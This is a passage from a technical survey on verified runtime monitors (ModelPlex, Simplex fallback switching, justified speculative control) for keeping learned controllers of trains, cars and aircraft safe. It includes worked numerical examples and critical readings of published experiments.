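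The controller monitor theorem assumes a model with a controller followed by a plant, a safety proof with a loop invariant, and a current state that satisfies the invariant. If a decision passes the monitor, then the envelope permits it, the state after the decision satisfies the invariant, and the plant has at least one run from that state. The safety proof shows that a permitted decision followed by the modelled motion preserves the invariant, so the train still satisfies it at the end of the cycle if it moves as the model describes.

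The theorem applies only if the invariant holds before the decision. At 20 m/s with 50 m left, the train can no longer stop in time, so the invariant is already false. A decision to brake still correctly passes the controller monitor, because the envelope permits braking without a guard.

The model monitor fills this gap, because its theorem guarantees that the invariant holds in the current state. In each cycle, the software first runs the model monitor on the motion that has just ended. The controller then makes its decision, and the controller monitor checks that decision before it reaches the motors or brakes. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that this second check comes before actuation because the decision has had no physical effect yet, so the software can still replace it with the fallback's.

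This arrangement needs both monitors. The model monitor runs once per cycle, so on its own it would detect a bad decision only after the train had carried it out. The controller monitor would not detect the weak brakes.

Both theorems depend on correct sensor readings. The monitors check the system only at those readings, so they cannot rule out unexpected motion in between. A guarantee that covers the time between readings requires an assumed bound on how far the real motion can deviate from the model. The prediction monitor is based on such a bound.

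### False alarms

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines both monitors by one-way implications. If the controller monitor returns "true", the controller model permits the action, and if the model monitor returns "true", the model can produce the observed change. A result of "false" does not prove that the model rules out the action or change. A monitor that always returned "false" would therefore meet the definition, but it would hand control to the fallback in every cycle, so a useful monitor has to reject as little as possible beyond what the model rules out.

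Some false alarms come from the derivation. Suppose the train accelerates from 10 m/s for two seconds on open track and the middle reading is lost. The next reading is 12 m/s, with the clock at one second. Two rounds of the model can produce this result, so the original formula, which allows repetition, is true. But the derived monitor checks only one round, which would give 11 m/s, so it rejects the pair of readings.

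Other rejections come from the model itself. The train's envelope does not include coasting, so the controller monitor rejects a⁺ = 0 even with kilometres of free track ahead. A train at rest with its brakes on fails the model monitor after one second, because the formula requires both v⁺ = −2 and v⁺ ≥ 0.

In practice, most problems with the model monitor come from its equations, which must hold exactly. A speed reading of 18.01 m/s instead of 18 m/s triggers an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer expect monitors from such idealized models to fall back "rather often". They address this by adding the expected errors to the model before proving it safe. For the water tank, they add bounds on sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance. The new monitor accepts an observation if some disturbance within the bounds could have produced it.

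If the train's braking rate may lie between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s², for example, one second of braking from 20 m/s may end at any speed from 17.9 to 18.1 m/s. The safety proof must then assume the weakest brakes, so the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 100 m to 105.3 m. The envelope becomes stricter, but small errors trigger the fallback less often. If alarms remain frequent, Mitsch and Platzer take this as a sign that the model is inadequate and needs revision.

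### When the derivation works automatically

Mitsch and Platzer also prove that a computer can always derive the monitors if the model consists of a controller followed by a plant, with no further loops inside either, and its differential equations have solutions in real arithmetic. For prediction monitors, the disturbance must also be a constant added to or subtracted from the rates of change. Under the same conditions, a computer can decide whether any proposed monitor is correct.

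That second result gives a crude way to find a monitor, which is to list all formulas and test them one by one. The step-by-step derivation is the practical way. It can't get stuck on these models, because only finding invariants for loops and differential equations requires ingenuity. The derivation removes the outer loop at the start, the models have no other loops, and the solutions of the differential equations replace differential invariants.

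A controller monitor is easier to derive than a model monitor because its derivation skips the differential equation. In the 2016 evaluation, KeYmaera X derived one for a ground robot whose equations have no usable solution. The other three cases were the water tank, an adaptive cruise control and a system that makes cars obey changing speed limits. Mitsch and Platzer measured a monitor's size by counting its arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. They compared the new method with their earlier one, based on the older prover KeYmaera 3. The times below are presumably in seconds.

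| Controller monitor | Operators, new method | Time to derive, new method | Operators, older method | Time to recheck, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.3 | 20 | 4.9 |
| Cruise control | 78 | 3.3 | 84 | over 1,000 |
| Ground robot | 108 | 23.4 | 121 | over 1,000 |
| Speed limit | 163 | 2.1 | 2,452 | 204.9 |

The new times are averages over 20 runs on an ordinary 2.4 GHz processor. They are for the faster of two versions, which uses preset locations for applying each rule. The slower version searched for the right location at every step, and its times ranged from 0.9 to 72.1.

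These monitors are small compared with the proofs behind them. The robot's safety proof took 3,350 steps, while its controller monitor has 108 operators. Evaluating a formula on concrete numbers takes time proportional to its length. Rounding could make a monitor's result wrong, so Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic to guard against this.

The older method split the proof into many branches, each ending with nearly the same conditions. The commercial program Mathematica then merged the duplicates. Since nobody had verified that simplification, KeYmaera 3 had to prove the final monitor correct again, which explains the long times in the last column. The new method rewrites the formula in place, so only one branch stays open and the monitor needs no simplification or second proof.

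Duplication enlarged model monitors the most. The older method produced one with 1,111 operators for the cruise control and one with 19,850 for the speed limit system, both too large for Mathematica to simplify. Mitsch and Platzer expected the new method to produce much smaller ones, but they had no figures for these two systems. Their only model monitor from KeYmaera X was for the water tank, and it had 58 operators, compared with 32 from the older method. The evidence for smaller monitors therefore comes from controller monitors, and most of the reduction comes from a single case.

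KeYmaera X was still early in development in 2016. Inside a diamond modality, it could not handle differential inequalities, which describe disturbances, or differential equations without usable solutions. As a result, it produced model monitors only for simple motion and no prediction monitors. The only prediction monitor in the evaluation was for the water tank, and deriving it in the older prover took 31 manual steps.

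According to its documentation, KeYmaera X still needs a solution to the equations to derive an exact model monitor automatically. For equations that can't be solved, it can now extract from the safety proof the regions to which the proof confines the motion. The monitor then checks whether the observed state lies in such a region.

The braking train with air resistance shows why this can be enough. Its safety proof uses only the fact that the stopping point never moves forward, and a monitor can check that fact directly:

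```
x⁺ + (v⁺)²/(2B)  ≤  x + v²/(2B)
```

This condition accepts some motions that the equations would never produce, such as that of a train with stronger brakes. Accepting them is safe because any motion that meets the condition preserves the invariant. For the same reason, the check is less sensitive to small modelling errors than a check against the exact equations would be.

Prediction monitors still do not seem to be derived automatically. The KeYmaera X reference page *object ModelPlex extends ModelPlexTrait with Logging* lists only controller monitors and model monitors as the kinds the tool can derive. KeYmaera X also has a function that wraps an unverified controller in monitor checks and adds a fallback.

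## Switching to the fallback controller

When a monitor detects a bad decision, another controller must take over in time to keep the train safe. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade the control software of industrial and military systems without stopping them.

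### An untrusted controller and a trusted one

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why such upgrades were risky. The standard protection against faults was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the majority's output. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version can send faulty commands to the plant. Simplex instead lets controllers give different commands, as long as each keeps the plant within agreed limits.

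Usually, an untrusted high-performance controller runs the machine, with a simple, trusted controller as the fallback. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the trusted controller before the machine leaves the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep it safe. For a train that falls back on full braking, these are the states that satisfy the stopping condition.

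Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps balancing it. Audience members could change the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked without making the control worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

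The decision module doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so that controller can be a neural network or a person. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two sorting programs, a slow, verified one and a fast, unverified one. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not alter them, then checks that the result is sorted. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program.

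Control commands are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject a command if it might lead to instability and otherwise accept it. The controller monitor similarly accepts a wasteful or odd command as long as the fallback can deal with the result.

### What the proof adds to Simplex

Simplex needs a switching condition and a trusted controller, but does not specify how to obtain either. Mitsch and Platzer note that related designs assume someone has verified the fallback by other means. With ModelPlex, the safety proof covers the fallback, and the switching condition comes from the same model. For the train at 20 m/s, the switching condition is a threshold of 130.75 m, below which the monitor rejects acceleration.

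ModelPlex also checks the plant separately. Sha and colleagues set limits on the plant's state, but they use them to judge the controller and switch to the fallback if it violates them. If weak brakes caused the violation, the fallback has to use the same brakes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. A model monitor can detect the change, but the proof of the fallback relied on the same model and may no longer hold.

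Mitsch and Platzer simulated both kinds of alarm on their water tank, with a controller that ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller chose too large an inflow. The controller monitor rejected this choice before it took effect, the fallback drained some water, and normal operation resumed. From 12 to 14 seconds, an unexpected disturbance added inflow equal to a twentieth of the pipe's capacity. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the water had already risen too far, and the fallback drained the tank again. The tank did not overflow either time, but the second time this was only because the disturbance was small.

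### What the fallback has to satisfy

Two formulas state what the train's fallback needs:

```
Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩(a = −B)
Inv → [a := −B; Plant] Inv
```

The first means that the envelope permits braking in every state that satisfies the invariant. It is valid because the braking branch of Ctrl has no guard. If braking had a guard, the monitor might reject the learner's action in a state where the fallback's action was also forbidden.

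The second formula means that braking preserves the invariant for one cycle, which the safety proof already shows for every permitted action. A fallback from outside the envelope, such as an existing autopilot, needs its own proof. Together the two formulas ensure that the train can brake for as many cycles as necessary and never needs a second fallback.

Finally, the switch must take effect within one control cycle. The guard allows for at most T seconds of acceleration, so the brakes must be working within T seconds after the last permitted acceleration began. The sensors, the monitor and the brakes all use part of that time.

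The formulas above can't establish this, because it depends on the computer and the brakes. A learner stuck in a long calculation could occupy the processor and keep the fallback from running. Sha therefore requires proof that the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted controller, that the trusted controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for. In the 1995 design, each subsystem normally has its own area of memory. Either the trusted controller has priority on the processor, or the system tracks how much processor time the untrusted program uses. The fallback should take over when the learner gives no answer, as well as when it gives a bad one.

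### When the switch comes a cycle late

A train is travelling at 20 m/s, 131 m before e. If it accelerates for one second and then brakes, it stops 25 cm before e. If the brakes respond one cycle late, the train accelerates for two seconds, covering 42 m and reaching 22 m/s. It then needs another 121 m to stop, so it passes e by 32 m.

To allow for the delay, the guard must use 2T in place of T:

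```
x + v(2T) + A(2T)²/2 + (v + 2AT)²/(2B) ≤ e
```

At 20 m/s this raises the threshold from 130.75 m to 163 m. The invariant must also change, because a train that only just satisfies the old stopping condition may still accelerate for another second.

Delays of this size can come from the architecture. In one version of Simplex, three computers monitor each other, and one of them controls the plant. Sha and colleagues prove that if the controlling computer breaks the limits, it loses control at most two sampling periods after the violation becomes detectable. Two cycles of delay would raise the train's threshold to 196.75 m. With a faster controller (T = 0.1 s), the threshold is 103 m, and a delay of one cycle adds only 3 m.

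The duration of the recovery itself can also matter. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup controllers because their designs set no real-time deadline for correcting a potentially unsafe course. The train's proof likewise guarantees that the train won't pass e, but not that it will have stopped by a certain time. That is enough for a fixed stopping point, but not if, for example, a level crossing has to be clear within ten seconds.

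### Giving control back to the learner

When the controller monitor rejects an action, the fallback can replace just that command. In the next cycle the learner proposes another, and the monitor checks it in the same way. Safety requires no waiting period because the fallback has preserved the invariant, the only condition that the controller monitor's theorem places on the current state.

A longer handover makes sense if the learner seems to have failed altogether, or if the fallback is a manoeuvre that only works when completed. It is also the cautious choice after an alarm from the model monitor. The controller monitor relies on the same model, which has just failed to match the observed motion, so passing its check is weak evidence that the learner's next action is safe. Before the learner regains control, the observed motion should fit the model again for some time. The state must also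 satisfy Init, because the model monitor's guarantee assumes a starting state that does. For the train, Init is the same as the invariant.

A learner with internal memory may also resume with outdated information. Sha and colleagues' procedure for new controllers would help here. The new controller first receives sensor readings and calculates commands that the system monitors but does not carry out. It takes over only once its output has settled.

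Frequent changes of control can be a problem even when every one of them is safe. Suppose a train ahead is moving away, so the scheduler keeps shifting e forward at 20 m/s. The learner always wants to accelerate, the fallback replaces single actions, and every cycle lasts a full second:

| Time | Speed | Distance to e | Distance the guard requires | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 131 m | 130.75 m | accelerate |
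| 1 s | 21 m/s | 130.5 m | 142.5 m | brake |
| 2 s | 19 m/s | 130.5 m | 119.5 m | accelerate |
| 3 s | 20 m/s | 131 m | 130.75 m | accelerate |

After three seconds the speed and distance are the same as at the start, so the pattern repeats for as long as e keeps moving. The train never violates the safety condition, but it brakes at full force for one second in every three. Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering, and it wears out brakes and upsets passengers.

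The common remedy is hysteresis, in which the fallback takes over at one threshold and returns control only at another with a larger safety margin. This is safe for the train, which may always brake for longer. Switches become less frequent, but here the total braking time wouldn't fall. The train gains 1 m/s per second of acceleration and loses 2 m/s per second of braking, so it must brake a third of the time to keep the same average speed.

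A less restrictive envelope helps more. In the version by Feng and colleagues that permits any acceleration between −B and A, the train could hold 20 m/s. Coasting for one second and then braking takes 120 m, so the guard would allow coasting with 131 m left, and an agent that had learned to coast would not trigger the fallback.

Feng and colleagues warn that a model which must cover every possible environment can force a machine to behave too cautiously. If the track might slope downhill enough to add 1 m/s² anywhere, the model must assume acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at only 1 m/s², which raises the threshold at 20 m/s from 130.75 m to 263 m. On level track, the fallback would then start braking about twice as far from e as necessary. If this happens often, the fallback does most of the driving, and the quality of the learned controller makes little difference.

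### Machines that cannot simply stop

Braking works as a fallback because a stationary train is safe, at least with respect to e. An aircraft in flight has no such state. Sha and colleagues provide a separate safety controller specifically for systems that are not fail-safe, meaning that a fault could cause damage unless something keeps controlling them. For these systems, the fallback must be a manoeuvre that the machine can safely continue, and that manoeuvre needs its own invariant.

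For an aircraft that must stay on one side of a boundary, a simple choice is to fly in a circle. Let x and y be its position, θ its heading, v its constant speed and ω its turn rate. The motion is x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ and θ′ = ω, and the centre of the circle does not move:

```
cx = x − (v/ω) sin θ      cx′ = v cos θ − (v/ω)(cos θ)ω = 0
cy = y + (v/ω) cos θ      cy′ = v sin θ − (v/ω)(sin θ)ω = 0
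```

The invariant is that the aircraft's whole turning circle, with radius v/ω, lies on the permitted side of the boundary. Turning preserves the invariant because the circle stays where it is, just as the stopping point of a braking train does. Any other action needs a guard that ensures the circle will still fit after one more cycle. At 100 m/s and a turn rate of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second, the radius is 2,000 m. An aircraft heading straight for the boundary must begin its turn at least 2,000 m away, and it may fly straight for another second only if it has at least 2,100 m left.

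This invariant holds only in still air, because wind carries the circle with it. A usable proof would need a bound on the wind and a limit on how long the aircraft circles. The aircraft must also have enough fuel to land afterwards. Other aircraft make the problem even harder because they can fly into the circle.

The fallback may also be a complete controller. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope so that the secondary controller can take over at any time. Engineers can trust this fallback because it is simple and has a long record. This is weaker evidence than a proof, but it applies to the real aircraft and not only to a model.

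### Other ways to decide when to switch

Other methods calculate more at runtime than ModelPlex does, and their guarantees don't all last equally long.

| Method | What the software computes in each cycle | How long the guarantee lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether an arithmetic formula is true | Without limit, if the model holds |
| Online reachability analysis | A set containing every state the machine could reach in the next few seconds | Until the end of those seconds, or without limit if the set ends inside a proven recoverable region |
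| Backup-policy simulation | A predicted run that takes the proposed action for one cycle and then follows the fallback | Until the end of the run, or without limit if it ends in a state that is safe forever |
| Control barrier function | The permitted action closest to the learner's, often by solving a small optimisation problem | Without limit, if the function is valid and its condition holds at every instant |

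Online reachability analysis can miss a danger just beyond its horizon. For example, a train travelling at 20 m/s, 70 m before e, is already certain to pass e because it needs 100 m to stop. A check that looks three seconds ahead still accepts the action, because even with constant acceleration the train covers only 64.5 m in that time. Feng and colleagues say that online methods mostly give such limited guarantees and often sacrifice precision or generality for speed. But these methods can use new information about the surroundings as soon as it arrives.

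Backup-policy simulation avoids this error for the train if every run continues until the train stops. From 20 m/s, the software would simulate one second of acceleration and 10.5 seconds of braking, and calculate that the train needs 130.75 m to stop. This matches the guard's threshold without requiring anyone to find an invariant first. But each run covers only one possible future. If the cycle length, slope or brakes can vary, the software must simulate the worst case, and someone has to show which case that is.

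A control barrier function can correct an action gradually instead of replacing it with full braking. A suitable function for the train is h = e − x − v²/(2B), the distance between its stopping point and e. One common condition is h′ ≥ −αh for a positive constant α. The allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. At 20 m/s with 130 m left, h is 30 m. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes −20 − 10a ≥ −30, which permits any acceleration a up to 1 m/s².

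The controller monitor rejects acceleration here because it checks the effect of accelerating for a full second. The barrier condition holds at the moment of decision, but the controller would have to ease off almost immediately to keep it true. A controller that acts only once per second therefore needs an extra margin, which the guard includes through T.

Barrier certificates, which resemble barrier functions, can also supply the switching condition for Simplex. Yang, Islam and colleagues use them to find a region in which the trusted controller keeps a hybrid system safe. Their decision module samples the plant's state at each time step. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a certificate to prove that the trusted controller is safe and automates part of the design that follows from it. As with ModelPlex, the guarantee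 has no time limit if the model is correct.

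## Reinforcement learning inside the monitor

Justified speculative control (JSC), the algorithm that Fulton and Platzer published in 2018, removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses, whereas a fallback controller corrects a bad action afterward. JSC restricts the learner only while the system behaves as the model describes. When the system deviates from the model, the learner may try any action, which is why the method is called "speculative".

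### The algorithm line by line

Slightly condensed, the algorithm is:

```
1  prev := curr := init;  last := NOP
2  while not done(curr):
3      if MM(prev, last, curr):
4          u := choose({a ∈ Actions | CM(a, curr)})
5      else:
6          u := choose(Actions)
7      prev := curr;  last := u
8      curr := E(u, prev)
9      update(prev, u, curr)
```

MM is the model monitor, CM is the controller monitor, and Actions is the set of everything the machine can do. The functions choose and update belong to the learner.

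Line 1 sets the starting state and records "no operation" as the last action. Nothing has moved yet, so the model monitor accepts. Line 2 repeats the remaining steps until the run ends, such as when the train arrives. Line 3 gives the model monitor the previous state, the last action and the current state. If the monitor accepts this transition, line 4 tests every action with the controller monitor and offers the learner only those that pass. A Q-learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explores with a random one, and in this case both come from the permitted list. If the model monitor rejects the transition, line 6 offers every action. Line 8 carries out the chosen action in the environment E, which may be a real machine or a simulator, and line 9 updates the learner's table or network.

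The published listing never updates the last action, so as written it would compare every motion with doing nothing. Line 7 corrects this by assigning to `last`, to match the paper's formal definition, which uses the previous action.

When the train is travelling at 20 m/s with 130 m left, line 4 allows the learner only to brake. If the brakes are weaker than modelled, the model monitor rejects the next transition, and line 6 then allows the learner to accelerate, however close the train is to e.

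Choosing among the actions the monitor permits uses more of what the learner has learned than overriding its choice does. As *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* explains, a neural network often returns a probability for each action, and JSC takes the most probable one that the monitor permits. Suppose a network assigns 50% to accelerating, 45% to coasting and 5% to braking, and the monitor forbids only accelerating. A fallback that replaces the network's first choice would brake, whereas JSC would coast.

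Testing each action separately works when there are only a few. If the train may choose any acceleration between −B and A, there are infinitely many candidates, so the software has to calculate the permitted range from the guard. At 20 m/s with 125 m left, for example, the learner could choose any acceleration up to about 0.47 m/s².

Line 4 also needs at least one permitted action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this requirement for shields, another name for monitors that restrict a learner's actions. A shield is non-blocking if it permits at least one action at the start and after every outcome that the model allows for a permitted action. The train's envelope meets this requirement because it always permits braking.

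### The safety theorem

Fulton and Platzer's theorem depends on a definition of when a model describes the environment accurately:

```
For every state s and action u:
if Ctrl permits u in s, then the real motion after u is a run of Plant.
```

If the accuracy assumption holds, the learner starts in a state that satisfies Init, and the safety formula `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe` is valid, then every state the learner reaches is safe, both during training and afterwards under the same restriction. The formal statement of the theorem omits the accuracy assumption, which appears only in the definition and the surrounding text. Without it the theorem would be false, because a real train with no brakes can pass e even if every decision was permitted.

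The proof follows the loop invariant through the algorithm. The first state satisfies Init and therefore the invariant. The model monitor accepts, so the learner picks a permitted action, and this decision is a run of Ctrl. By the accuracy assumption, the motion that follows is a run of Plant. The safety proof shows that Ctrl followed by Plant preserves the invariant, so the next state satisfies it too. If the model monitor accepts this transition, the same argument applies to the next cycle. The argument does not depend on how the learner chooses among permitted actions, so the theorem covers every learning method.

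The last step of the argument also requires a monitor that accepts every transition the accurate model can produce, because model monitors can give false alarms. In a Simplex design, a false alarm switches control to the fallback and loses some time, but in JSC it removes the protection.

Gaps in the model have the same effect, even ones that look harmless, such as the train model's lack of a case for standing still. Suppose the train has stopped 25 cm before e. After a second at rest, the model monitor rejects the transition, and the learner is allowed to accelerate. If it does, the train covers 50 cm in the next second and passes e. Anyone using JSC would first have to add this case, as the highway model in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* does by setting a stopped car's acceleration to zero.

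Reinforcement learning theory usually treats the environment as random, with fixed probabilities, while the theorem covers every behavior the model allows. Fulton and Platzer defend this choice in *Safe AI for CPS*, a later review of their work. They argue that a disturbance with a 5% probability cannot safely be ignored, because it may still happen at some point on a long drive. If the 5% applies independently to each control cycle, the chance of at least one disturbance in 100 cycles is over 99%.

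### Using the policy after training

After training, the designers may want to extract the policy and use it without further learning. According to Fulton and Platzer's original paper, the theorem extends to extracted policies if a known safe fallback policy is available. Their review says the theorem implies that extracted policies are safe, but doesn't mention this condition.

The condition matters because the learner never observes the effects of forbidden actions. Suppose a Q-table starts with zeros and the learner loses one point for every second of the journey, so the estimates for actions it has tried become negative. At 10 m/s with 30 m left, the monitor has never let it accelerate, so that entry is still zero, the highest in its row. A policy that takes the highest entry would therefore accelerate in the states where the envelope forbids it. A neural network would instead extrapolate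 its estimates for forbidden actions from states where those actions were allowed, which makes the estimates unreliable.

The controller monitor therefore must stay in place after training. If it rejects the policy's action, the fallback controller acts instead. In his slides for a talk also called *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer describes the monitor as useful during learning and crucial after deployment. Engineers can remove the monitor only if they prove that the trained network never picks a forbidden action in any state satisfying the invariant.

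### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer combined JSC with Q-learning and tested it on the simulated cruise control in which ordinary Q-learning had often crashed. The state consists of the distance between two cars and their relative speed. The rear car can widen the gap, close it or keep the relative speed constant. The envelope always permits widening the gap, but permits closing it only when a guard condition holds and keeping the relative speed only when that speed is zero.

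After training, they tested each policy from 12,848 starting states. A run counts as "fall behind" if the rear car brakes so often that it loses the car in front, and as "steady" if the rear car neither crashes nor falls behind.

| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
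| 10,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The zeros match the theorem's prediction, which suggests that the implementation was correct. A car that always widened the gap would also never crash, so the zeros are not evidence of learning. The steady column is more informative about learning. After 100,000 steps, JSC drove well from 3.7% of the starting states, compared with 0.6% for ordinary Q-learning.

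The paper says that JSC had "significantly fewer" fall-behind states and concludes that it learns more efficiently, but the table shows more than five times as many such states for JSC in every row. The claim about steady states does agree with the table. However, if we count only the starting states from which the car didn't crash, the shares of steady runs are similar: 3.7% for JSC and 3.1% for ordinary Q-learning after 100,000 steps, and 2.4% and 4.0% after 10,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods avoided crashes from different starting states, but it suggests that JSC mostly turned crashes into falling behind and did little to teach the car to follow well.

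In the next experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%, a movement the model does not allow for. JSC's policies now crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, while ordinary Q-learning's policies crashed from 10,950, 10,546 and 10,561. Fulton and Platzer write that JSC crashed from fewer than 10 out of 20,000 starting states, but each row of this table also adds up to 12,848. They attribute all of JSC's crashes to the injected errors.

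These low numbers can't be credited to speculation. JSC's policies fell behind from about 96% or more of the starting states, and losing two units seldom matters for a car that keeps widening the gap. The experiment also didn't include a version that braked after every alarm, so it doesn't show whether free choice is better or worse than a fallback.

### A reward for returning to the model

The last experiment changed the learner's goal during speculation. The model monitor only returns true or false, so Fulton and Platzer turned it into a number that measures how far the observed motion is from the model's prediction. In the train's monitor, the equation v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ would become the error |v⁺ − v − a⁺t⁺|, and the position equation would change in the same way. After one second of weak braking from 20 m/s, the errors are 0.5 m/s and 0.25 m. The learner gets a larger reward for a smaller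 error, which is meant to lead it back to states where the model fits.

| Probability of a position error | Crashes with JSC | Crashes with the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

In Fulton and Platzer's slides for a talk on the paper, the last figure is 24, so either the slides or the paper presumably contains a misprint. The paper gives only one count for each setting, and a fall from 41 to 34 could easily be chance. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

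This reward can also teach a learner unsafe behaviour. Suppose the train's brakes are weak but its motor works as modelled. Braking then produces a prediction error and accelerating produces none, so a learner rewarded only for matching the prediction learns to accelerate towards e. To prevent this, the reward would also have to penalise violations of the guard or the invariant.

### After a mismatch

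Line 3 of the algorithm checks only the most recent transition. If that transition fits the model, the learner goes back to the permitted actions, regardless of earlier transitions. But the theorem's proof depends on the invariant holding in every cycle, and a single earlier mismatch may have broken it.

Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s with 101 m left, and the learner brakes, which is the only permitted action. The brakes fail for one second and then work perfectly again. During that second the train covers 20 m without slowing, which leaves 81 m. The model monitor raises an alarm, but the train needs 100 m to stop even if the learner brakes now. After one second of braking, the train is moving at 18 m/s with 62 m left, exactly as the model predicts from the previous state, so the monitor accepts. It also accepts every later second of braking, even though the train runs 19 m past e.

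This doesn't contradict the formal results. Fulton and Platzer guarantee safety only if the model monitor has accepted every transition since the system started in Init. Their algorithm, however, treats the protection as restored after one good transition, and a designer could easily assume that the guarantee is restored too.

The remedy is the same as for handing control back from a fallback. The software should rely on the guarantee again only when the state satisfies the invariant and the motion has fitted the model for some time. The induction can then restart from that state, provided the machine continues to move as modelled. Checking the invariant alone can miss a lasting fault such as weak brakes.

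### Speculation or immediate fallback

Fulton and Platzer base their case for speculation on the fact that a permitted action is safe only according to the model. Once the observed motion contradicts the model, its list of safe actions may be wrong too. In an example from their slides, the model omits an obstacle, and an action it lists as safe ends in a crash. Restricting the learner to the listed actions could prevent the one manoeuvre that would help.

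A fallback proved safe in the same model has the same weakness. The aircraft that circles near a boundary is safe in still air, but a 10 m/s wind towards the boundary moves its circle about 1,250 m closer on every turn, so it eventually crosses if it keeps circling. A learner free to fly directly away from the boundary could escape.

For the train with weak brakes, the fallback is clearly better. At 20 m/s with 140 m left, the learner brakes, and after one second the train is moving at 18.5 m/s with 120.75 m left. The model monitor raises an alarm. If the fallback keeps braking, the train stops 6.7 m before e. If the learner accelerates for the next second before braking, the train overshoots e by 25 m. Restricting the learner to the permitted actions would not help, because the guard requires only about 114 m and so allows the acceleration.

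The argument for speculation shows that the model's advice is no longer justified, but gives no reason to think the learner's is better. JSC keeps the learner away from forbidden actions while the model fits, so the learner may have no experience of them when an alarm lifts the restriction. It would then have to learn by trial and error in an emergency, and its first error may crash a real machine.

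Neither option comes with a general guarantee. A fallback can replace a rejected decision before it takes effect, but the monitor can detect a mismatch between the actual motion and the model only after it occurs. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, recovery would be certain only if the fallback had taken over when the mismatch began. In their review, Fulton and Platzer likewise call speculation a "best-effort attempt" and say that no guarantee remains unless the deviations are bounded. If the designers know a bound, they can include it in the model before the proof, so that deviations within it no longer count as mismatches.

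These examples suggest that a machine that can stop safely should use the fallback at the first alarm. Braking helps against many faults, including weak brakes, an unexpected slope and a wrong speed estimate. Speculation makes more sense when the fallback visibly isn't working or the machine has no safe state to retreat to. It also makes sense in a simulator, where a crash does no harm and the learner can practise in states that the model doesn't cover. In their review of a related question, Fulton and Platzer similarly accept switching to an unverified model only as a last resort.

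Later work moved away from free speculation. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* uses several candidate models and discards those that observations contradict. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose learner takes images as input, keeps the action filter but drops the model monitor, so no alarm can lift the filter's restrictions.

### What can change without a new proof

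The theorem requires only that the learner's `choose` function return an action from the list, and do so in time. The proof does not refer to `update` or to the reward, so engineers can replace Q-learning with another algorithm, train a larger network, change how much the learner explores or redesign the reward without a new safety proof. The controller can also keep learning in service, since each update changes only which permitted action it chooses.

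These changes can still affect the timing. If a larger network needs 1.5 seconds per decision instead of one, the guard with T = 1 s no longer protects the train. The safety formula is valid for every positive T, so the old proof still applies, but the monitor must use the new value. At 20 m/s, the longer decision time raises the threshold for accelerating from 130.75 m to about 146.7 m. If A or B changes, for instance after a change of brakes, the proof also still applies, but the monitor must use the new values.

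Engineers do need a new proof if they change the model, for example by changing the differential equations, weakening a guard, changing the safety condition or permitting another action. If they add coasting to the learner's actions, the existing monitor will reject it, and the learner can't use it until someone proves an envelope that includes it. They can remove actions without a new proof as long as every state keeps at least one permitted action, which for the train means keeping the brakes.

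Changing the reward doesn't affect the proof, but it can change how much a modelling error matters. A learner rewarded only for speed tends to accelerate until the monitor stops it, so the train often runs with no distance to spare. A learner that is also penalised for hard braking has a reason to slow down earlier. Both trains stop before e if the brakes match the model, but if the brakes are a quarter weaker, only the train that uses up its whole margin passes e.

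## When the real plant departs from the model

The proof for the train assumes brakes that deliver exactly 2 m/s², a clock that never drifts and a fixed end point. Every real machine departs from its model somewhere, which Mitsch and Platzer call "an annoying fact of physics". A monitor can detect many of these departures, but whether the machine stays safe afterwards depends on how large they are and how much safety margin the design includes.

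### Sources of mismatch

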